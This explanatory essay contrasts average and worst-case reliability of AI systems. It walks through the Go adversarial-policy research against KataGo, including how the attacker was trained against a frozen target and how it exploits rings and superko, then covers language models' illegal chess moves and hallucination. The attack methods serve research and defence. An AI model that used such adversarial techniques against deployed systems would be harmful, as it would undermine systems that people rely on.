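Silver's company is betting that an agent can learn almost anything from its own experience. Go is a good test of how thorough such learning is, because the best Go programs have played millions of games against themselves and now beat any professional on even terms. Yet by 2023 researchers had trained a program that lost to amateurs but beat the strongest public Go program in nearly every game.

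### Two measures of strength

A program's average-case performance is how well it does against the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent that gives it the most trouble:

average case = Σ p(o) × w(o), summed over every opponent o

worst case = the smallest w(o) for any opponent o

- p(o) is the share of the program's games that it plays against o.
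- w(o) is the program's win rate against o.

Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents equally often. It wins 99.9% of its games against 999 of them, but only 3% against the last. Its average win rate is 99.8%, and its worst-case win rate is 3%.

The results that earned Go programs the label "superhuman" all concern average performance. Lee Sedol and the professionals who lost 60 online games to AlphaGo Master were trying to win by playing good Go, and none had spent months searching for a way to make the program fail. Elo ratings also reflect only average performance.

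*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) relates the worst case to exploitability, a measure from game theory of how much more an ideal opponent could gain against a particular player than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. But any opponent that reliably beats a program provides a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

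### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play doesn't reliably protect against such opponents, even though each copy of the program is trying to beat the other. Some idealised forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice a network learns only from the positions that it and its past versions reach. If it wrongly evaluates some kind of group as safe, the other copy makes the same mistake and doesn't attack the group. The program then never suffers the loss that would correct the error, however many games it plays.

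Strength can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research suggested that this matters less as players of a game like Go improve. Wang and colleagues found a clear exception. Their attacking program lost to most amateurs but beat a program that beats professionals.

### The attack on KataGo

The target was KataGo, a free program that David Wu built on AlphaZero's method. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but could not see its parameters. They trained their attacker much as AlphaZero trains, with three changes:

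- The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When the attacker's search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
- Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose. A beginner that lost every game to the full program would have had little to learn from.

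The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

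The researchers then trained a second, far more effective attacker against the protected version of KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows how often this attacker won when KataGo played without the passing rule. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, and the attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
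| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With so few games, its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

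The second attacker aims to capture a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but plays elsewhere, and for most of the game its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

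The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports Wu's theory of the cause, which is that KataGo may have learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the loop in one and broke it in the other. The network's activity differed strongly in a few places in one layer. Later training against the attack changed the activity there in a similar way.

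### People learned the trick too

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

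Other people have since used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The attacking program did much worse against opponents it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The human results are better evidence that these programs share the weakness, because people could adapt the trick to each one.

The forum post's title is defensible if "superhuman" means that no prepared person can beat the program. But professionals and many amateurs had used KataGo since its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness until people learned how from another program.

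### Three attempted defences

Wu responded quickly, and from December 2022 started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and the attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But with about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits.

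Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. They wanted a program that would not lose through blunders a person would avoid, and that would take a lot of computation to train an attacker against. Go looked like a favourable case because the programs were already far stronger than people, an opponent could make only legal moves, and a novice could learn to avoid the first weakness that needed fixing.

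For the first defence, Wu gave KataGo extra training on attack positions. The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. A newly trained ring attacker still won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits, though the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports only 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu then added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which used a larger, longer ring and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits against a network from May 2024.

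They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones where it would need to capture a stone back immediately. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. The attacker uses the extra move to rescue a group that had looked lost. This "gift attack" won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but became less effective as KataGo searched more.

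The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. Training the ninth attacker took 26% as much computation as training the final KataGo. An attacker from outside the arms race took less than 5% as much to train. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

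The third defence was a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. This might make it hard to recognise a large ring, which can span much of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which uses attention to connect distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but the ring attacker, after further training, beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

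| Defended program | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, with attack positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

These figures show that none of the defences stopped a new attacker. They cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the transformer program was weaker than KataGo to begin with.

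Defending against a known attack was much easier. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust, but developers would first need a way to find them with less computation.

### Has anyone closed the gap since?

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They took 24 positions from the original attack, each with a ring already on the board, and played 30 games from each. The attacker won 70% of its games against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. This is a real improvement, but they did not retrain the attacker against the new network, and earlier defences had also worked well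 until somebody retrained the attacker against them.

Self-play probably does not fully explain this weakness. Tseng and colleagues had suspected it because changing the network design did not help, but Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still usually failed. Rings are also rare in human games, so either kind of training would provide few examples.

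Wu gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the fundamental problem unsolved. Groups can differ in how many liberties they have, the size of their enclosed spaces and how they interact with other groups, and these features combine in far too many ways to cover with examples. People, by contrast, usually need only a few examples to understand the idea.

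KataGo has since begun switching to transformer networks. According to its training website, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began moving to them in August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient. Their published ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks, so they measure average-case strength, not how the new design would fare against a newly trained attacker.

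A match in July 2026 gave a better idea of how far ahead of people KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap and had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). 천's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move but won the last by 11.5 points. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin needed the handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

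The deciding game was mostly a quiet contest for territory. So in ordinary play, the best human player needed two extra stones and far more time to have a fair chance. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it nine stones.

### Does a weakness matter if it never comes up?

Players who use KataGo to review their games can reasonably ignore this weakness, because large rings almost never appear in ordinary play. If the program's advice is excellent in every position they are likely to reach, its worst case matters little to them.

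However, this holds only where nobody is trying to make the system fail. If a weakness comes up in one ordinary game in a million, a program that plays 10,000 games a year would encounter it about once a century. But an opponent who knows how to create the position can make it come up in almost every game. Keeping the program private doesn't necessarily help either, since people have beaten FineArt, whose code is not public, with a trick first found in KataGo.

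Unusual inputs can also arise without an attacker. Wu used KataGo to map the best play on a 9 × 9 board, and it kept refuting its own moves. He spent a few months training a separate network for that board, but many of its evaluations remained doubtful. Some positions still had a win rate of about 70%, although under perfect play each would be a definite win, a definite loss or exactly even.

### Other specialised systems

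The attacks show that a specialised system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. The evidence is strongest for Go programs trained by AlphaZero's method. Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which Timbers and colleagues attacked a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits per move.

Evidence from other games is more limited. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu applied AlphaZero's method to Connect Four and Chomp, where they could check moves against exact solutions. The programs played strongly but not perfectly. Adding the exact solutions to training produced perfect play in full games on one Chomp board, but not on another or in Connect Four. These experiments show that self-play can leave errors even in simple games, but not that a weak opponent could exploit them.

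Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The methods that beat professionals at poker aim more directly than ordinary self-play for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and related methods have mastered the board game Stratego. These methods may be more robust, but they would also need testing against opponents trained to beat them.

Unlike a Go program, AlphaFold 2 has no opponent, and natural proteins do not change to exploit its errors. Its average accuracy therefore predicts its performance in ordinary use better than a Go program's win rate predicts its results against an attacker. But a high average does not guarantee an accurate prediction for any particular protein, especially one unlike those in the training data.

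The KataGo case does not show that specialisation causes such weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

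## Versatile but inexact: language models on tasks with one right answer

KataGo almost never fails in ordinary play, and it took a specially trained opponent to expose its weakness. Language models have a reputation for failing in ordinary use. Their mistakes are easiest to count on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

Chess is a convenient way to test language models on an exact task. Their training text contains the rules and a huge number of recorded games, so missing information cannot explain an illegal move. A short program can check whether a move is legal, and a specialised chess program such as Stockfish can estimate how good it is. But the models improve so quickly that a chess result means little without its date and the names of the models tested.

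### Chess results from 2025

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games of chess. They included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In some games the models had to move immediately, and in others they could reason first. In a "blindfold" mode, the model received only the moves played so far and had to work out the position itself.

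Liu and colleagues compared the language models with two simple programs. One picks a legal move at random. The other, Maia-1100, imitates amateur players and has a rating of about 1,600 on the chess website Lichess, roughly the level of an average player. No language model beat Maia-1100, and a few ranked below the random player, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to give a legal move. Most models could not play effectively without a list of the legal moves, so the researchers gave them one. Several still gave moves that were not on the list.

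Ignorance of the rules does not fully explain these results. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked models which piece stood on a given square and where it could move. The best reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered almost perfectly, yet o3 could not beat an amateur-level program. Reasoning did help, because nearly every model played badly when it had to move without reasoning first.

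Other tests from that year gave similar results. *LLM Chess* (2025) pitted more than 50 models against an opponent that made random moves and found that many could not reliably finish a game, let alone win. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40% of them. Epoch AI also gave five chess players 20 puzzles each, and the top two solved 75%. The sample was small, but its puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, so the players did not have an easier test.

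### Legal moves in unfamiliar positions

A model might play legal moves because it has learned the rules or because it has read many similar games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate the two with three sets of 500 positions:

- common openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games
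- positions reached after ten random moves by each side, none of them in the database
- positions with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares

The rules are the same in all three sets of positions, so a model that applied them reliably should rarely make an illegal move in any of them. Pleiss and colleagues gave each model positions as text and asked for the best move in each, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5 gave an illegal or unreadable move in 33.8% of all positions, and in at least 70% of those with randomly placed pieces. Two newer models showed the same pattern.

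| Share of illegal moves, March 2026 | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Format partly explains the last figure for Claude. In 200 of those 500 positions, it began reasoning despite the instructions and was cut off by a length limit. Without those answers, the rate is 54.3%.

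Positions with randomly placed pieces may also be harder for reasons other than novelty. For example, the player to move may be in check, which leaves few legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on these positions, though a competent player would be unlikely to make illegal moves in half of them.

They also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. They measured quality by the average loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) compared with Stockfish's preferred move, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With randomly placed pieces, reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from about 850 centipawns to 299. If more than 30% of the answers had been illegal, those moves alone would have pushed the average above 299, so reasoning must have cut their share from at least 70% to no more than 30%. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per random position, compared with 3,400 in common openings.

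Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised, because each extra token brought a smaller percentage improvement in unfamiliar positions. But the absolute improvement was largest in those positions, at about 550 centipawns, compared with 40 in common openings. A more cautious reading is that GPT-5 could apply the rules to unfamiliar positions, but did so unreliably and used many tokens.

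For comparison, the engine Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, made no illegal moves in the 1,500 positions. It cannot make one, because ordinary code lists the legal moves and the engine chooses among them. The result therefore doesn't show that its network understands the rules better.

### Ratings in 2026

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs a public tournament for language models called Game Arena. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tournament's chess rules. A model receives the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it gives an illegal move, it learns only that the move is invalid. After four failed attempts in one turn, it loses the game.

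Among the models available in February 2026, the best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives newer ratings, published in November and based on 8,838 chess games between 39 models. The table shows some of these ratings.

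| Model | Game Arena chess rating |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,372 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,315 |
| o3 | 931 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was not among the 39. The table shows rapid progress. Under the Elo formula, o3, one of the leaders in ChessArena, would have an expected score of less than 2% against Gemini 4 Carbon. However, skill at one game did not guarantee skill at another. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in chess and checkers but last in one of the simplest grid games in the same tournament.

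These ratings are not comparable with a human player's, because Game Arena sets the weakest model's rating to zero. o3 was rated 1,009 when DeepSeek V3.2 was the weakest model. Its rating dropped to 931 on the November list, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest.

The ChessBench benchmark uses yet another scale. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its results that Claude wrote in July, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 1,149, whereas Game Arena rates the same model at 1,315. ChessBench also scores legality by multiplying the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move.

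In its summary, Claude attributes the models' weak play to losing track of the board, but the summary's figures only partly support this. GPT-5.4 followed the rules better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 0.810, but GPT-5.4's rating was 120 points lower. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than Game Arena's.

The strongest chess engines are far ahead. Stockfish 17.1 was rated about 3,650 in March 2026 on CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. CCRL ratings are not comparable with Game Arena's.

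Princeton researchers made a fairer comparison in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). They tested several models against the same eight engines and fitted the results to the Lichess scale. The expected scores they report imply ratings of about 2,200 for a Gemini model and 2,070 for OpenAI's Sol, both with high reasoning effort. A Leela Chess Zero network was rated 2,987 on this scale, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). That is nearly 800 points above the Gemini model, which gives the network an expected score of about 99% against it. Each language model played only 32 games, so its rating is approximate.

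### Is the network design to blame?

Most general language models are transformers that write one token at a time, whereas a chess engine examines thousands or millions of positions before it moves. In 2024, DeepMind researchers tested whether a transformer could play chess well without such a search. They trained one with 270 million parameters, about 0.15% as many as GPT-3, on positions from 10 million games. It learned to predict Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move.

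To choose a move, DeepMind's program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. *CHSM8* (2026) gives a lower range, 2,230 to 2,580, for a group of recent searchless programs that includes DeepMind's, based on games against Stockfish. By either measure, a transformer can judge chess moves very well without search. But ordinary code supplied the legal moves, so the experiment didn't test whether the network could follow the rules by itself.

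ChessArena provides more direct evidence about language models. Liu and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small general model that ranked near the bottom of their list, and trained it further, first on text about chess, then on selected games played in ChessArena, and finally by reinforcement learning, with Stockfish's evaluation of each move as the reward. When given a list of legal moves, the trained model outranked every other model that did not use extended reasoning, including much larger ones. The network design had not changed, so the improvement must have come from training.

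But the training has to match the task closely. CHSM8's developers also tested C1-4B, a language model trained to solve chess problems but not to play whole games. It drew 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none.

The Princeton researchers built their own chess model, Queen. A network from Leela Chess Zero processes the board position, and a language model with 4 billion parameters turns the result into a move and an explanation. Seven rounds of training raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697, although one round lowered it by about 100 points. Novaknown reports that without the Leela network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Most of Queen's strength therefore seems to come from the Leela network, and training taught the language model to put that network's evaluations into words.

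*CHSM8* also reports that 6–11% of Queen's answers were missing or illegal, and the testers had to generate them again, allowing only legal moves. A model can therefore choose strong moves and still break the rules, probably because it writes each move as text and nothing checks that the move is legal, although such a check is easy to add in chess.

Another solution is to have a language model write an engine instead of playing. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated engines written by AI coding agents at up to about 2,096. If the code for the rules is correct, such an engine never makes an illegal move, even if the model that wrote it would be an unreliable player.

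### How small error rates add up

A small chance of error at each step can become a large one over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n. A model that makes a legal move 99.5% of the time would complete about 82% of 40-move games without an illegal move (0.995^40 ≈ 0.82).

| Legal moves | 40-move games without an illegal move |
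| --- | --- |
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that language models that write one token at a time cannot be made reliable. If any token can make the answer wrong, he said, the chance that the answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

Errors in chess come in clusters, whereas the argument depends on them being independent. When weak models in Game Arena needed many retries, typically only 10–20% of those retries came in the first half of the game. Some games also contain many more errors than others. If a model makes illegal moves 5% of the time in one game out of ten and never in the rest, 99.5% of its moves are still legal on average, but about 91% of its 40-move games contain no illegal move, compared with 82% if the errors were spread evenly.

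LeCun's argument also depends on errors being final. Reasoning models can detect and correct mistakes, and in Game Arena a model can try again after an illegal move. If each attempt failed independently 0.5% of the time, four failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion moves. Retries are less effective in practice, because a model that has misread the board may misread it again.

Correction also depends on someone or something noticing the error. Game Arena checks every move, but nothing automatically flags a wrong date in a letter, and the model may rely on that date in its next paragraph. The formula p^n is therefore a poor forecast for tasks with a checker (a program or procedure that independently decides whether an answer is correct) and a better one for tasks without.

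### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how their reliability falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

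Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. Newer models have far longer horizons. The difference between the two horizons still matters, because headlines usually use the 50% figure, and few people would rely on an assistant that fails half the time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute would explain much of this pattern. The success rate would then be

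success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. This is the same calculation as p^n, with minutes in place of moves. For a horizon of one hour, it predicts 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes, close to METR's 15. It would also predict 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute.

The last prediction is the least certain, because estimating a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks and almost no errors in the tests themselves. The horizons are also averages over METR's tasks, so they can hide a kind of task on which a model always fails, just as benchmark scores can.

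### Why language models invent facts

When a language model makes an illegal chess move or invents a fact, it produces text that resembles a correct answer but is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Ofir Nachum and Santosh Vempala, showed that next-token prediction can lead to invented facts even if the training text contains no mistakes.

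Their proof compares two tasks: writing a valid answer, and judging whether a given answer is valid. For the second task, half of the test answers are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. In its simplest form, the result is

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own answers that are errors.
- mis is the share of test answers that the model misjudges. The model counts as judging an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|E|.
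- |V| is the number of valid answers, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it judges valid and their actual share of the training distribution.

The inequality holds because a model that rarely wrote errors would also be good at recognising them. It would give most valid answers a high probability and most errors a low one, so its probabilities could be used to tell the two apart. A model that cannot tell valid answers from errors must therefore write errors.

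A question about a person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 20% of the test answers, its error rate when writing its own answers is at least 2 × 0.2 − 1/364, or about 40%. Writing an answer is harder than judging one here because the model has to avoid all 364 wrong dates.

Birthdays are especially difficult because they follow no pattern. By contrast, a network can, at least in principle, learn the rules for legal chess moves and apply them to new positions. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model's error rate on such arbitrary facts as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

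The result depends on δ being small. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never state a false birthday, but it would be badly calibrated, because its training text rarely contains that answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that next-token prediction keeps δ small, since a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them. The inequality therefore applies mainly to a model trained only to predict text. It does not show that every language model must invent facts, because further training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

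According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess after such training because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Training a model to score well on such tests therefore also trains it to guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 75% sure of its answer can expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from saying "I don't know". A model that is less sure does better to decline.

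This scoring would reward models for not answering when they are likely to be wrong, but it would not supply missing facts. A model also benefits only if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will keep answering and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

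## Whether generality must cost precision

Chess engines never make illegal moves and language models still do, so it is tempting to conclude that a system must give up precision to become versatile. The argument runs:

1. A network has a limited number of parameters and its developers have a limited training budget, so each extra task leaves less for the others.
2. A specialised system can use exact rules, a simulator and a search designed for its one task.
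3. At equal cost, the specialised system will therefore be more precise.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that learning other tasks does not help with this one.

Similar arguments are older than AI. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, cite the psychologist Thorngate, who proposed in 1976 that no theory can be general, accurate and simple at the same time. They express the trade-off as a formula:

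S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

- S is simplicity, which falls as the system and the organisation behind it become more complex.
- A is accuracy.
- G is generality.
- α and β set the shape of the curve.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and S is 0.5. A system with a generality of 0.1 can reach an accuracy of 0.70, while one with a generality of 0.5 reaches only 0.50. But if developers accept more complexity and S falls to 0.2, the more general system reaches 0.74, making it more accurate than the simpler specialist. The numbers are invented and the formula is only an illustration, but it shows why the words "at equal cost" matter.

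Some experiments support the argument when size or computing requirements are taken into account. DeepMind's Gato, for instance, did worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on them. In a newer example from the chip maker NVIDIA, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes Nano-CC, a small language model trained specifically for programming contests. With one attempt per problem, Nano-CC earned 48.5% of the points on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra earned 45.5%, although it uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token. On two other sets of contest problems, the larger model was ahead by 3 points and 1 point.

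### Three objections

Skills can transfer between tasks, even within specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), uses one network for many matrix sizes. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) found in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* that sharing strategies between sizes improved its overall performance. A language model has many more opportunities for such transfer, because a proof, a program and a physics problem often need the same steps.

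Costs are also rarely equal in practice. A general model serves many kinds of customer, so its developer can spend far more on it than anybody would spend on a system for one task. Hasan and colleagues give the example of BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained mainly on financial text. It was more accurate than the general model GPT-3 on financial tasks, but OpenAI's next general model, GPT-4, then beat it on specialised financial tasks.

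Finally, general models can also use exact rules, simulators and search. Developers can train a general model on the same exact scores as a specialised system, or let it call a specialised system as a tool. A language model that sends each chess position to Stockfish plays as well as Stockfish, provided that it copies the position and the reply correctly. The precision still comes from a specialised program, which partly supports the view that general models are less precise, but the user gets both versatility and precision.

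### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models apply the reinforcement learning that produced strong game players to language models. Ficek and colleagues describe one such training loop, for programming problems, in detail:

1. The model receives 64 problems and writes 16 complete attempts at each, including its intermediate reasoning.
2. A computer compiles each program and runs it on test cases.
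3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
5. The updated model starts again with new problems.

The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other attempts at the same problem. The standard formula is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

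If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems that it can solve some of the time.

A confident style can win over human raters, but it gets no reward here if the program fails. The signal is still crude, because an attempt can contain up to 255,000 tokens and gets a single reward at the end. Training therefore also reinforces any mistakes that the model made and later corrected. AlphaGo's self-play had the same problem with bad moves in games that it won.

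OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first large reasoning model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped o1 find its own errors, break problems into parts and try another approach when one failed. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1,673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o, which did not have this training.

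Reinforcement learning contributed much less to NVIDIA's small model. Ficek and colleagues first trained the model on 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, written by the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised its IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 percentage points. When they skipped the worked solutions, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 21.7% to 24.9%. The specialist therefore learned most of its skill by imitating a general model, though the computing budget was too limited to show how far reinforcement learning can go.

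### AlphaProof: a proof as a game

A computer can check a mathematical proof if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. A mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the loop:

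1. A version of Gemini translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. A language model suggests proof steps, and a search based on AlphaZero's explores them, looking for either a proof or a disproof.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Training on the verified proofs strengthens the language model, which can then solve harder problems.

In theorem proving, a position is a list of what remains to be proved, and a move is the next line of the proof. A proof can continue in any number of ways, unlike a game of Go with its fixed list of moves, so the language model has to supply a short list of promising ones. A poor translation of a problem into Lean does little harm during training, because Lean can still check a proof of whatever statement results.

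AlphaProof is specialised, since it only proves statements in Lean, but it is built around a pre-trained language model. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, also trained a language model using Lean's proof-checking results as the reward, so this approach does not depend on DeepMind's design.

### AlphaEvolve: programs that compete

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, uses general language models to improve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate and gives it a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next:

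1. The system picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop repeats.

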